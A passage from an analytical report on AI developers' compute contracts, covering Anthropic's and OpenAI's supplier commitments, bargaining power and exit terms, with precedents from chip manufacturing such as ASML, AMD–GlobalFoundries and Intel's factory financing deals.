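| One supplier, with a data centre few others want | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 |

Another standard model of bargaining gives different numbers. In it, the two sides take turns making offers and lose money each day they don't agree. An outside option matters only if it is better than what the party would get without it. If delay hurt both sides equally, each would get 50, and the second supplier's offer of 40 would not change the split. A side that loses more from each day of delay gets less. How much a developer loses each day depends heavily on whether it needs the compute for training or for serving customers.

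### Moving inference and moving training

A developer can easily copy a trained model to another data centre. A small group of chips can answer a customer's request on its own, so the developer can move its traffic gradually and use spare chips in many places. Most of the cost of switching suppliers is in software. The same code runs with few changes on Nvidia GPUs in any cloud, but Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips need different code to run a model efficiently. The developer has to write that code for each type of chip and update it as its models change.

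Moving a large training run is much harder. Thousands of chips work on the same model and constantly exchange results, so slow connections hold up all of them. Semafor reported that Amazon planned to join several buildings into a single cluster for Anthropic with its own high-speed network. A developer cannot replace such a cluster with spare chips in a dozen places. It can save a copy of the unfinished model and continue elsewhere, but it first has to find another cluster of a similar size. If the new cluster uses a different type of chip, engineers must also rewrite and test the training software. Reinforcement learning is easier to move than other training, because part of it, generating the model's attempts, is inference and can happen almost anywhere.

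Anthropic says it trains and runs Claude on three types of chip (Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs), though it still calls Amazon its primary training partner. This does not mean that it can move a training run from one type to another halfway through. The software that assigns work to different chips took "years of significant investment to build", according to the prospectus that Forlini quotes. Data Center Frontier's *Inside Anthropic's Multi-Cloud AI Factory* says most developers rely overwhelmingly on one cloud company and one chip maker.

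Developers' own chips also suggest that inference is easier to move. Anthropic is helping to design an inference chip, according to *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs* (Martindale, 2026). The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn reports that OpenAI has developed one with Broadcom.

### What happens after a cut-off

Klein and colleagues observed that newspaper publishers generally own their presses, while book publishers generally do not. A newspaper has to be printed on the day and close to its readers, whereas a book can wait and be printed on any press in the country. Compute fits neither case exactly, because inference is urgent but easy to move, while a large training run can wait but is hard to move.

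If a supplier cuts off the chips that serve customers, the developer loses sales immediately. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $185 million a day. If it lost a quarter of its serving capacity and could not replace it, it would lose roughly $46 million a day, assuming that sales fell in proportion. Some customers might never come back. If the supplier cuts off training chips instead, the developer can keep selling its existing models while its next one is delayed. The delay may cost it more in the end, but it has weeks or months to negotiate.

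A developer that loses serving capacity can partly compensate by using its research chips to serve customers. Serving customers takes only a minority of Anthropic's compute, so the company could make up for a large loss if its software let it move the chips quickly. It would have to cancel experiments, and safety research would be easy to cut, so a dispute about serving capacity could reduce safety work even if the supplier had no opinion about that work.

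### How well the theory fits compute

Hold-up requires an investment that loses value outside the relationship. Rented chips are a poor example, because the developer doesn't own them and many other companies want them. The developer's specialised investment is in its software and its engineers' knowledge. Amazon says its chip engineers talk with Anthropic's engineers almost daily, about everything from low-level optimisation to the design of future chips. Much of what Anthropic's engineers learn this way would be useless on a TPU. A developer that uses only Nvidia chips has less to lose by changing cloud companies but more to lose by leaving Nvidia.

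The contracts are almost certainly incomplete. Some of Anthropic's run for as long as 20 years, Forlini reports, and nobody can predict what chips or models will look like by then. Prices and minimum payments are much easier to specify than how quickly a supplier must repair a fault or deliver new machines that it also needs itself. Anthropic warned investors that its suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs".

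Anthropic has worked hard to secure alternative sources of chips. It plans to buy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD capacity, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026). Wallstreetcn reports that the company has also ordered about $250 million of chips from Fractile, a British start-up, and hired the founder of Google's custom chip business to build a chip team. Such options can strengthen Anthropic's bargaining position before any chips arrive, and Liang (2026), in *Anthropic's multi-platform AI strategy pressures Nvidia pricing power*, describes this effect on Nvidia. But TSMC makes most leading chips, whoever designs them, so a problem there would affect several of Anthropic's alternatives at once.

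Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX, a competitor, $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for computing capacity on Nvidia GPUs. Cape Fear Advisors notes that either side can cancel the agreement. Anthropic's code should run on another company's Nvidia GPUs with few changes, so this capacity ought to be among the easiest to replace. But if SpaceX cancelled during a shortage, Anthropic would have to bid for whatever chips were available. Anthropic could afford to do that, but a smaller developer might have to accept whatever terms SpaceX asked for.

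Scarcity explains more of the suppliers' current power than specialised investments do. Klein and colleagues distinguish a quasi-rent from a monopoly rent, which an owner earns because competitors cannot offer enough of the same thing. A chip shortage works like a monopoly rent, and it gives suppliers power over every buyer, including those that have not yet signed a contract. The high prices Anthropic paid for short-term compute in the third quarter look like the effect of a shortage, since there is no sign that any supplier had locked it in. Being able to run Claude on any chip does not help much if nobody has chips to spare. Chips also need electricity, and in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes names compute and energy as the company's biggest hurdles.

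More data centres would limit suppliers' influence where it comes from a shortage, but they would not help a developer whose software runs on only one company's chips.

### Suppliers can be trapped too

Once a company has built data centres for an AI developer, it can be in the same position as the owner of the printing press. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centres, reported that Amazon had well over a gigawatt of capacity in the final stages of construction for Anthropic, its main customer there. Amazon could not move those buildings, and fewer companies know how to use Amazon's own Trainium chips than Nvidia's. If Anthropic left, Amazon might have to accept a low price from another customer. Amazon is also one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, so it would lose in that way too. Many cloud companies depend on a few large AI developers in this way.

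Minimum payments protect the supplier, much as General Motors' promise to buy from Fisher protected Fisher's machinery. They also give the developer a reason to stay, because it has to pay even if it moves its work elsewhere.

A supplier's dependence on a customer changes with the market. While chips are scarce, Amazon could probably find other tenants for most of its data centres, so it would not worry much if Anthropic threatened to leave. If demand for AI fell, Amazon would need Anthropic badly, and Anthropic could push for lower prices or more freedom to reduce its orders. Its bargaining power would still depend on how much it had already promised to pay.

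## Contracts to buy compute and to sell through clouds

A developer usually has to order a large amount of compute before the data centre exists. The contract has to cover years of construction, delivery and use, and its terms determine who loses money if the data centre is late or the developer needs fewer chips than it expected.

### From reservation to payment

The developer first reserves capacity. Zinner reports that Anthropic has committed to buy computing capacity on Google's chips for delivery between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion. The supplier then needs land, electricity, chips and money, and a signed contract with a well-known customer helps it borrow. Some suppliers have very few resources of their own. In August 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $44.6 billion to Nscale, a British data-centre company with 2025 revenue of $33 million (Cape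 Fear Advisors, 2026, *Adding It Up: The Other Side of the Headline*).

A developer can keep more freedom by securing data centres first and ordering chips later. Under its Anthropic Direct plan, Anthropic's partners find the sites and power and run the data centres, and Anthropic leases the chips inside them. Anthropic secures the buildings early but puts off ordering chips until its "specific compute needs are more certain". Chips and other equipment make up most of a data centre's cost, so much of the spending stays undecided until then. Even so, Forlini reports that Anthropic has already committed to $125.2 billion of rent over five years under this plan, before interest.

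The supplier delivers capacity in tranches, or blocks, and hands over each one as it gets power and chips. Sean (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that a cloud company cannot count on the money until it has delivered the capacity. Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was running late.

Once the capacity is running, a take-or-pay commitment sets a minimum that the developer must pay whether or not it uses the chips. If a developer has promised a cloud company at least $10 billion a year and uses only $7 billion of compute, it also owes the remaining $3 billion. Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon require a shortfall payment like this, with some adjustments and exceptions.

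Minimums also make competing offers less useful. If a rival offers the same compute for half the price, switching would raise the developer's costs, because it would still owe the original supplier $10 billion. But if the developer's needs grow to $15 billion a year, it can make the two suppliers compete for the additional $5 billion. A fast-growing developer may therefore be able to bargain hard over its next contract even if it has no bargaining power over its existing one.

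Outsiders know most of these terms only from the summaries in Anthropic's prospectus. The 33 documents that Anthropic published with its first filing include a chip lease and several financing agreements, but Rijo lists no contract for buying cloud capacity among them.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

The published totals for Anthropic's commitments run from about $475 billion to roughly $900 billion, mainly because they count different things.

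| Date in 2026 | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October, first public filing | at least $475bn | Cloud compute only |
| 26 October, same filing | up to $750bn | Cloud compute and chip leases |
| 2 November, amended filing | $895.4bn | All compute and infrastructure commitments |
| 10 November, amended filing | $900.9bn | All purchase and lease obligations, mostly compute |
| November, final prospectus | roughly $900bn | The same, nearly all compute and infrastructure |

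The October figures come from Kahn. The higher one matches the sum of the cloud purchases, the rent under Anthropic Direct and the upper estimate for the Google chips. The increase of about $145 billion the following week probably came more from a fuller count than from new orders, since Anthropic had left the totals in its October table blank.

Zinner reports that, in the final prospectus, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, slightly more than the $69.8 billion in the 2 November version. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), about half of the total, $451.6 billion, falls due before the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

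Anthropic may never have to pay some of the $895.4 billion. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in *Anthropic, Amended* that $213.8 billion, or 24 per cent, is in arrangements that someone can end or that depend on a condition, such as the supplier raising money, finding a site or getting a permit. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to the cloud company Lambda disappears if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its facility. Only $4.3 billion of the conditional money falls due in the first twelve months, so almost all of what Anthropic owes in the year to September 2027 is firm, but the headline total exaggerates what it is certain to owe after that.

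Anthropic also goes without the chips if a condition is not met. The company warned investors that its suppliers rely on outside financing, and that "contracted capacity may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered" if that financing becomes unavailable. Elon Musk wrote in October that debt markets had almost stopped lending to companies that depend on AI data centres for their revenue. His company SpaceX competes with those companies for Anthropic's business, so he had an interest in making that claim.

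Even the $900 billion total may be incomplete. Akamai, which runs a global network of servers, has told its investors that Anthropic committed about $11.6 billion to it, but Cape Fear Advisors (2026) noticed in *Adding it Up: Four of Eighteen Ties Are Named on Both Sides* that Anthropic's prospectus does not name Akamai. The total may still include that commitment.

### When Anthropic may leave

Anthropic's four largest cloud contracts differ mostly in how easily it can get out of them.

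| Supplier | Amount | Ends | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3bn | July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and does not put it right |
| Amazon | at least $110.0bn | April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and does not put it right |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9bn | mid-2033 | After the same kind of breach, or for any tranche that Microsoft has not delivered |
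| SpaceX | up to $120.5bn | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other |

The minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft add up to $276.2 billion. Sean calculates that they average about $34 billion a year if Anthropic spreads them evenly over the contracts. Anthropic would still owe the minimums if it lost customers, found a cheaper supplier or decided to train fewer models, because none of the exits from these contracts depends on its own situation.

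SpaceX agreed to much looser terms with Anthropic. By October the two companies had enlarged their deal from $1.25 billion a month to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the compute, which Anthropic expects in December. At that rate Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $37 billion a year, more than its average annual minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined. One quarter would cost $9.3 billion, almost as much as Anthropic's total compute bill for the third quarter of 2026.

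The right to leave helps whichever side has better alternatives at the time. If demand for AI falls, Anthropic can drop the SpaceX capacity within months and keep only the contracts it cannot end. While chips are scarce, SpaceX can threaten to take them back. It could give notice on one agreement in January and have the chips by early April, which would leave Anthropic very little time to replace so much capacity. Musk wrote in May that "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's" (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*). So far SpaceX has used its position to sell Anthropic more capacity, and the October terms moved the earliest date for giving notice from August 2026 to January 2027.

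### OpenAI's plans and contracts

OpenAI's best-known totals are spending plans, so they are not directly comparable with Anthropic's signed commitments. In February 2026 OpenAI told investors it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. A presentation it prepared in July for a computing deal put the figure for 2026 to 2030 at about $856 billion, 43 per cent more. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, cautions that part of the increase could come from a wider definition, because the February figure covered compute and the July figure covered computing power and infrastructure.

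Anthropic's compute spending in the first nine months of 2026 and its commitments through 2030 total about $470 billion. OpenAI's plan is around 1.8 times as large, although Anthropic will surely sign more contracts before 2030.

OpenAI also expected its revenue to rise from roughly $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. If revenue grew by the same percentage every year, it would total about $760 billion over the five years, less than the cost of compute and infrastructure alone. OpenAI expected to burn $278 billion in cash over the period, $27 billion less than it had projected in May. Stan explains that planned spending could rise while the cash burn fell because OpenAI's partners are paying for much of the construction.

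Two contracts account for much of what OpenAI has promised to spend on compute. It has a five-year, $300 billion agreement with Oracle, and it trained its Astra-6 model at Oracle's data centre in Abilene, Texas. Microsoft announced in October 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy a further $250 billion of services from Microsoft's Azure cloud, and that Microsoft had given up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute. The announcement did not include cancellation terms.

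OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so there is no contract-by-contract summary of its exit rights like the one in Anthropic's. Oracle counts its OpenAI contract in its "remaining performance obligations", the contracted work it has yet to deliver. Accounting rules generally exclude work that a customer can cancel without a substantial penalty. OpenAI therefore probably cannot cheaply cancel whatever part Oracle has counted, though the two companies could still agree to change the terms.

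### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

Anthropic's customers, many of whom can leave at short notice, have promised much less. Kahn reports that in June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver to customers. Even if customers paid all of it within a year, it would cover only 15 per cent of the $70.7 billion that Anthropic owes its suppliers. Most customers will presumably keep paying even though no contract requires them to.

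Suppose that Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026 had been 20 per cent lower.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Actual | Sales 20% lower, compute bill fixed | Sales 20% lower, compute bill 20% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0bn | $13.6bn | $13.6bn |
| Compute and infrastructure | $9.9bn | $9.9bn | $7.9bn |
| Left for all other costs | $7.1bn | $3.7bn | $5.7bn |

With a fixed compute bill, a 20 per cent fall in sales removes almost half of the money left for salaries and everything else. If Anthropic could cut its compute as easily as its customers can cut their use of Claude, that money would fall by only 20 per cent.

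Part of the bill was flexible, because $5.0 billion of the compute came under short-term commitments. To make up for the lost sales, Anthropic would have had to drop about two-thirds of that short-term compute. But serving customers took only about 27 per cent of its total compute in the first half of the year, so serving 20 per cent fewer tokens would free only about 5 per cent of its chips. The rest of the savings would have to come from research, generated training data and staff use, and safety work competes for the same chips.

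Sales at this reduced level would bring in $54 billion a year, about $16 billion less than the commitments due, before Anthropic paid any salaries. The company could afford this for a while. It held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and expected to keep about $117 billion from its share offering. But the commitments rise to an average of about $117 billion a year between late 2027 and the end of 2030, which would widen the gap to around $63 billion a year. Cancelling the SpaceX agreements would close a large part of that gap.

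This is a pessimistic case for a company whose revenue grew by 47 per cent in a single quarter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans its purchases around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so that it can still pay if demand disappoints. According to EconoTimes, he also acknowledged that a developer with too little capacity may lose customers to its competitors. That caution is probably why Anthropic bought expensive short-term compute in the third quarter, when demand was higher than it had ordered for. Anthropic has signed several of its largest contracts since Amodei spoke, so it is unclear whether it still plans as cautiously.

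Anthropic is also trying to make its revenue more predictable. It offers businesses lower token prices if they sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments of their own, which passes some of its risk on to them.

The mismatch also affects decisions about who may use a model. Anthropic estimates that customers who violated its usage policy supplied 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. If it cuts such customers off, it loses their payments immediately and still owes its suppliers the same minimums. Anthropic can afford this more easily than a developer that is short of money.

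### Selling through the clouds

A bank that buys Claude through its existing account with Amazon's cloud does not have to approve a new supplier. Amazon bills the bank, keeps its fee and passes the rest to Anthropic.

Sales through the three big cloud platforms made up 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). The share for the first nine months was 44 per cent, which implies that it fell to about 40 per cent in the third quarter. Platform sales still grew, to about $6.8 billion in that quarter compared with $7.8 billion in the previous two combined, but direct sales grew faster.

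Anthropic does not publish these fees, but they could be large. At an assumed rate of 20 per cent, it would have paid the platforms about $2.9 billion in nine months, compared with the $2.4 billion it spent on serving customers in the first half of the year. A host that raised its fee could therefore reduce Anthropic's profits considerably.

The fees also make developers' revenue hard to compare. If a customer spends $100 on Claude through Amazon, Anthropic counts the full $100 as revenue and records Amazon's fee as a cost. OpenAI leaves sales through its cloud partners out of its annualised revenue figure. A developer that sells heavily through clouds can therefore look larger than one with the same sales that counts them differently.

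Because the cloud company has the customer's contract, Anthropic could lose many of those customers if its relationship with the cloud company broke down. The bank in the example could keep its Amazon account and switch to another model there, which may be easier than moving its data to another cloud. But a customer that would rather keep Claude than stay with Amazon can buy it from Google, Microsoft or Anthropic, so no single platform can cut Anthropic off from the market. A platform that dropped Claude would also lose its fees from Claude sales and perhaps some customers.

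A host can also see which companies use Claude, how much they use and which versions they prefer. FTC staff found that such partnerships can give cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others may not be able to get. Anthropic warned that what its suppliers learn "could inform their competitive strategies". For example, if Google noticed that law firms on its platform were moving from its Gemini models to Claude, it could offer them a discount.

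As suppliers, Amazon and Google know how much compute Anthropic has ordered from them, and as resellers they know roughly how fast it is selling what it makes with that compute. By combining the two, they may be able to judge quite accurately how badly Anthropic needs the next delivery when a contract comes up for renewal. They can estimate Anthropic's outside option, while Anthropic has to guess at theirs.

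### How exposed the suppliers are

Suppliers also depend on the developers, some much more than others. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon equal about 19 per cent of the contracted work of Amazon's cloud business. Oracle had $664 billion of contracted work at the end of August 2026, almost ten times its revenue for the previous financial year. If that figure includes all $300 billion of OpenAI's contract, OpenAI accounts for 45 per cent of it. Amazon could probably absorb the loss of its largest AI customer, but losing OpenAI would force Oracle to rewrite its plans.

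Oracle has had to raise a lot of money to build for these customers. Scott (2026), in *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts Over $300 Billion OpenAI Computing Deal*, reports that it sold $20 billion of new shares in the first quarter of its 2027 financial year, which began in June 2026. Apart from refinancing, it limited further fundraising up to 2030 to another $20 billion, half in shares and half in debt. Oracle also uses financing from its suppliers. Some customers pay in advance or provide the hardware themselves, which moves part of the risk from Oracle to them because they have more to lose by leaving.

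In November Oracle announced that it had secured all the capital it needs for its current round of investment. It does not expect to bring in more cash than it spends until the second half of its 2028 financial year, which begins in December 2027. Until then, a late or reduced payment from OpenAI could seriously harm Oracle.

On 8 October 2026 investors appeared to react to this dependence. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had told investors its annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion, against the $70 billion that had circulated a few weeks earlier. Shares in CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, fell 8 per cent that day, Oracle 6 per cent, AMD and Broadcom 5 per cent and Nvidia 3 per cent. The higher figure came from investors who had added sales through cloud partners to make OpenAI comparable with Anthropic, and OpenAI had not lost any customers. Cape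 Fear Advisors found that none of the affected companies mentioned OpenAI in an official filing that day or the next, and notes that the sequence of events does not prove that the report caused the falls. Still, CoreWeave and Oracle, which rent data centres to OpenAI, fell more than Nvidia, which can sell its chips to almost anyone.

The smallest suppliers depend almost entirely on future payments. Only $2.6 billion of the $103.4 billion in take-or-pay contracts that Nscale listed in September was active. SB Energy, a developer owned by the Japanese investment group SoftBank, is building data centres for OpenAI in Ohio and Texas. It reported about $439 billion of future work, compared with $213.5 million of revenue in 2025, and expected only about $1 billion of that work to become revenue within two years.

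A supplier in that position has a legal right to its money, but that right is of little use if the developer cannot pay. It would probably accept a delay or a smaller minimum before suing the customer its business depends on. Its lenders might push for the same, because a half-finished data centre is poor security for a loan.

SpaceX has described its own position as much safer. In June it told the SEC, the US securities regulator, that the capacity it rents to Anthropic "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because of the shortage of compute, and that its business therefore did not depend substantially on the agreements. In the third quarter one customer supplied 34.5 per cent of SpaceX's revenue, about $5.0 billion, and Bloomberg reported that the customer was Anthropic. SpaceX's claim can hold while the shortage lasts, but without the shortage the company could lose a third of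 its revenue on 90 days' notice.

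## A precedent from chip manufacturing: customers who pay for factories

Chip manufacturers also have to pay for capacity years before they know how much of it they can sell. Since 2009 they have shared that cost with customers, investment firms and the US government. Many of the terms are public, and some of the contracts are old enough to show what happened when a buyer needed fewer chips than it had promised to buy.

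### Why so few companies make leading-edge chips

Factories make chips by using light to print patterns on thin silicon discs called wafers, a step known as lithography. Each new generation of chips has smaller features and needs more precise machines. With older machines, a factory has to print the finest patterns in several passes, which takes more equipment for the same number of wafers. Machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light need fewer passes but cost far more. ASML, the Dutch company that dominates lithography, reported that its new machines sold for an average of €27.4 million in 2013. An EUV machine now costs well over €150 million.

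The cost of a whole factory has risen too. AMD spent about $1.9 billion on a factory in Dresden that opened in 1999. In 2022 Intel and the investment firm Brookfield agreed to put about $29 billion into two factories in Arizona. That is about $14.5 billion each, roughly four times the cost of the Dresden factory after inflation.

Most of this cost is the same whether a factory is full or half empty. Developing a new manufacturing process also costs about as much for one factory as for ten, so a company needs very large sales to earn the money back. In the early 2000s about 25 companies made leading-edge chips, and now only TSMC, Samsung and Intel do. Many of the others became customers of TSMC, which can spread its costs over all of them.

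### ASML's customers pay for research

In 2012 ASML was developing EUV machines and machines for 450-millimetre wafers, which have 2.25 times the area of the usual 300-millimetre wafers. Both projects were expensive, and ASML could not be sure how soon manufacturers would buy the machines. It asked its largest customers to share the risk, and ASML's *Form 6-K* (2012) gives the terms. Intel joined first, and TSMC and Samsung followed.

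| Customer | Stake in ASML | Price of the shares | Research funding, 2013–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 15% | €2.51bn | €829m |
| TSMC | 5% | €0.84bn | €276m |
| Samsung | 3% | €0.50bn | €276m |
| Total | 23% | €3.85bn | €1.38bn |

ASML paid all €3.85 billion from the shares to its other shareholders and reduced the number of their shares to match, so only the €1.38 billion went into research. It told investors that it did not need its customers' cash but wanted the customers to share the risk and the reward.

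The customers got few rights in return. Dutch foundations held their shares, and the customers could vote only in exceptional cases, such as a merger that would change the nature of ASML's business. They could not sell the shares for two and a half years without ASML's consent, and none of them could raise its stake above 19.9 per cent for six years. ASML also promised to make the results of the research available to every chip manufacturer. These limits also protected the customers from one another, since TSMC was unlikely to want to depend on a supplier that Intel controlled.

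Even so, ASML paused one of the two projects, its work on 450-millimetre machines, in November 2013 "following our customers' decision", in the words of its annual report. Intel had committed €553 million to that project, 40 per cent of all the research money in the programme. ASML moved the engineers to other work, much of which overlapped with their previous work, and began talks with Intel about where to spend the money instead.

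The customers did not need votes to bring about the pause, because ASML had no reason to build machines that nobody planned to buy. The same companies placed the orders and funded the research, so it is hard to tell whether the orders or the funding mattered more. The pause was easy because the funders no longer wanted the machines. It is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if an AI developer wanted to stop a project its investors still wanted.

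EUV went better. The trade publication Electronics360 linked a 2015 order for 15 machines to the customers' earlier commitment, and manufacturers began using EUV for high-volume production in 2019. Intel had put the most money into ASML but did not use EUV in volume until 2023, several years after TSMC and Samsung.

### AMD promises to buy from its former factories

AMD owned its factories until 2009, when it moved them into a new company, GlobalFoundries, with money from the government of Abu Dhabi. AMD kept some of the shares and signed a long-term agreement to buy wafers from GlobalFoundries. The two companies have renegotiated it many times since, usually because AMD's needs or GlobalFoundries' abilities had changed.

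AMD and GlobalFoundries at first argued mainly about price. In 2011 they agreed that AMD would pay for one generation of chips according to how many worked, which left GlobalFoundries with the cost of faulty production. In March 2012 AMD gave up its remaining shares in GlobalFoundries and accepted take-or-pay terms for that year, like those in AI developers' cloud contracts, so AMD now carried the risk that it would need fewer chips than it had agreed to buy.

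In December 2012 AMD cut its fourth-quarter wafer purchases from GlobalFoundries to about $115 million and agreed to pay $320 million for the reduction, almost three times what it was paying for the wafers it took. AMD was short of money, and GlobalFoundries accepted a promissory note, a written promise to pay later, for more than half of the $320 million (Clarke, 2012, *AMD recasts foundry deal to save cash*). AMD also had to promise to buy about $1.15 billion of wafers in 2013 and another $250 million in the first quarter of 2014.

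GlobalFoundries had good reasons to be lenient. It depended heavily on AMD's orders, and Abu Dhabi's state investment companies owned large stakes in both businesses, so they would have lost money on both if AMD had gone bankrupt. Amazon and Google are in a similar position with Anthropic, because they supply it and also own its shares.

The agreement also restricted where AMD could buy its chips. This became a serious problem in 2018, when GlobalFoundries stopped developing the next generation, 7-nanometre chips. AMD had no vote on that decision, and it needed newer chips to compete with Intel. In January 2019 the companies agreed that AMD could buy chips of 7 nanometres and smaller from other manufacturers, while GlobalFoundries remained its only supplier for older generations, according to AnandTech's *AMD and GlobalFoundries Update Wafer Share Agreement Through 2024*. AMD moved its best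 processors to TSMC. It became free to buy all its chips elsewhere in May 2021, twelve years after the original agreement.

By then chips were scarce, and the minimums had become useful to AMD. GlobalFoundries had to reserve a minimum amount of capacity for it each year from 2022 to 2024, again on take-or-pay terms. Evertiq reported that AMD also paid for some of the wafers in advance. AMD had paid to take fewer wafers in 2012, but now it wanted to be sure of getting them. It expected to buy about $1.6 billion of wafers over the three years. Seven months later the companies raised the total to $2.1 billion and extended the agreement to 2025, according to AnandTech's *AMD and GlobalFoundries Wafer Supply Agreement Updated Once More*.

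### Intel sells shares of its factories

Intel designs chips and makes them in its own factories. In 2022 it began selling minority stakes in some of these factories to investment firms, which let it raise money for construction without issuing new Intel shares.

Brookfield agreed to put $14.2 billion in cash into the two Arizona factories for 49 per cent of the company that would own them. Intel contributed assets and cash worth $14.8 billion for the other 51 per cent. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2022), Intel builds and runs the factories and appoints four of the seven board members. Some decisions, including taking on more debt, merging the company or making a major change to its business, need more than a simple majority, so Brookfield can probably block them. Intel also has to produce and sell a minimum number of wafers.

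A deal with Apollo in 2024 put tighter limits on how Intel used its factories. Apollo's funds agreed to pay about $11 billion for 49 per cent of a joint venture with rights to the output of Fab 34, a factory in Ireland. Intel kept the factory itself and its intellectual property, and it appointed most of the joint venture's board. However, Intel's *Form 8-K* (2024) lists several promises about production:

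- Intel had to buy a minimum number of wafers from the joint venture, at manufacturing cost plus an agreed margin.
- It had to give Fab 34 priority over its other factories that used the same process and equipment.
- It had to pay damages in various circumstances if it missed the minimum. With other payments for underperformance or early termination, Apollo could receive up to 140 per cent of the purchase price, or about $15.4 billion.

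If Intel's sales fell, it would have to cut production at a similar factory before cutting it at Fab 34. Apollo could therefore affect where Intel made its chips without a majority on any board or a view on chip production.

In July 2025 Intel cancelled planned factories in Germany and Poland and slowed construction in Ohio, because it had expanded faster than its sales had grown. None of these projects had an outside co-owner with guaranteed volumes. Intel might well have made the same cuts without the Apollo deal, since stopping a barely started factory is cheaper than idling a working one.

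In April 2026 Intel agreed to buy back Apollo's share for $14.2 billion. Apollo's side had invested $11.2 billion, so it gained 27 per cent in less than two years. Tom's Hardware's *Intel buys back 49% stake in Ireland Fab Joint Venture* reports that Intel planned to use its own cash and about $6.5 billion of newly raised money. The original contract gave Intel no right to buy Apollo out until about seven and a half years after the factory's completion, except in special circumstances. Intel therefore probably had to negotiate the price, and it could afford the buyback because its business had recovered.

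### The US government becomes a shareholder

In August 2025 the US government agreed to pay Intel $8.87 billion that it had already awarded for chip production, and took shares in return. It was to receive up to 433.3 million shares (Intel, *Form 8-K*, 2025), or 9.9 per cent of the company (Bloomberg, *US Takes Nearly 10% Intel Stake, Clinching Unorthodox Deal*, 2025). Fortune (2025) reports a figure of $11.1 billion, which includes money that Intel had received earlier.

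The government's shares carry votes, although Fortune described them as non-voting. The government must vote for the board's candidates and recommendations, but it can vote as it likes on proposals that would break the agreement or seriously damage its relationship with Intel. In most votes, the stake strengthens Intel's board against the other shareholders, and Intel warned investors that their influence would shrink.

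The government also received warrants to buy up to 240.5 million more shares at $20 each, which it can use only if Intel's stake in its own manufacturing business falls below 51 per cent within five years. Intel's shares were trading at $24.80 when the deal was announced. The board can still sell the factories, but the other shareholders would lose money when the government bought shares at a discount.

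In exchange, the government released Intel, as far as the law allowed, from most of its obligations under the original grant, including conditions on how it used the money. The government usually has to vote the shares it received with the board, so it may have less formal say over the factories than before.

Most of the government's influence came from the grants it had not yet paid and from its wide powers over the laws and rules that affect Intel's business. A few weeks before the deal, President Trump publicly called Intel's chief executive conflicted and unfit for the job. Intel told investors that the government's stake and regulatory powers could together limit the company's future deals.

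### What is different about AI

| | Chip manufacturing | AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| Who provides money | Customers paid for ASML's research. Investment firms and the government funded Intel. | Cloud companies and chip makers fund developers that buy from them. |
| Who places the orders | ASML's funders | The developers |
| Who owes minimum payments | AMD to GlobalFoundries, Intel to its joint ventures | Developers to cloud companies |
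| How long the equipment is useful | Often decades | Perhaps five years |
| Who else could use it | Few companies, since a factory suits particular processes | Many companies, while chips are scarce |

ASML's customers gave it both money and orders, which made their views hard to ignore. In AI, compute suppliers fund developers, who place orders with them. If orders mattered most at ASML, developers should have considerable influence over what their suppliers build. Anthropic's engineers already discuss the design of future chips with Amazon's. The funders' incentives also differ, because Intel earned nothing when ASML spent more on research, whereas a cloud company gains when a developer it has funded spends more on compute.

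Chip factories also stay useful for much longer than AI chips. GlobalFoundries was still selling 12- and 14-nanometre chips to AMD under a contract that ran to 2025, about nine years after it started making them. Apollo's deal with Intel let Apollo wait more than twelve years before exchanging its stake for Intel shares, whereas the Apollo-led loans for Anthropic's Google chips depend on a five-year lease. If one company spends $10 billion on a factory that lasts 20 years and another spends $10 billion on AI chips that last five, a year of disuse wastes $500 million of the factory's value and $2 billion of the chips' value. A pause is therefore a bigger risk for a lender to an AI project.

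Anthropic's minimum payments to Google and Amazon run until 2033 and 2036, longer than most chips installed today will be worth using. This limits its freedom to choose a new supplier with each generation of chips. If one of these suppliers fell behind, Anthropic would still owe the minimum and could find itself in AMD's position in 2018.

### Lessons about control

Limits on voting rights seem to keep funders from taking over a company, and Anthropic's suppliers probably hold non-voting shares for a similar reason. But these limits don't cover contracts and orders. Apollo's most useful right was Intel's promise to fill one factory before others. A similar promise from an AI developer, such as to run a certain share of its work on one supplier's chips, could affect its decisions more than a board seat would.

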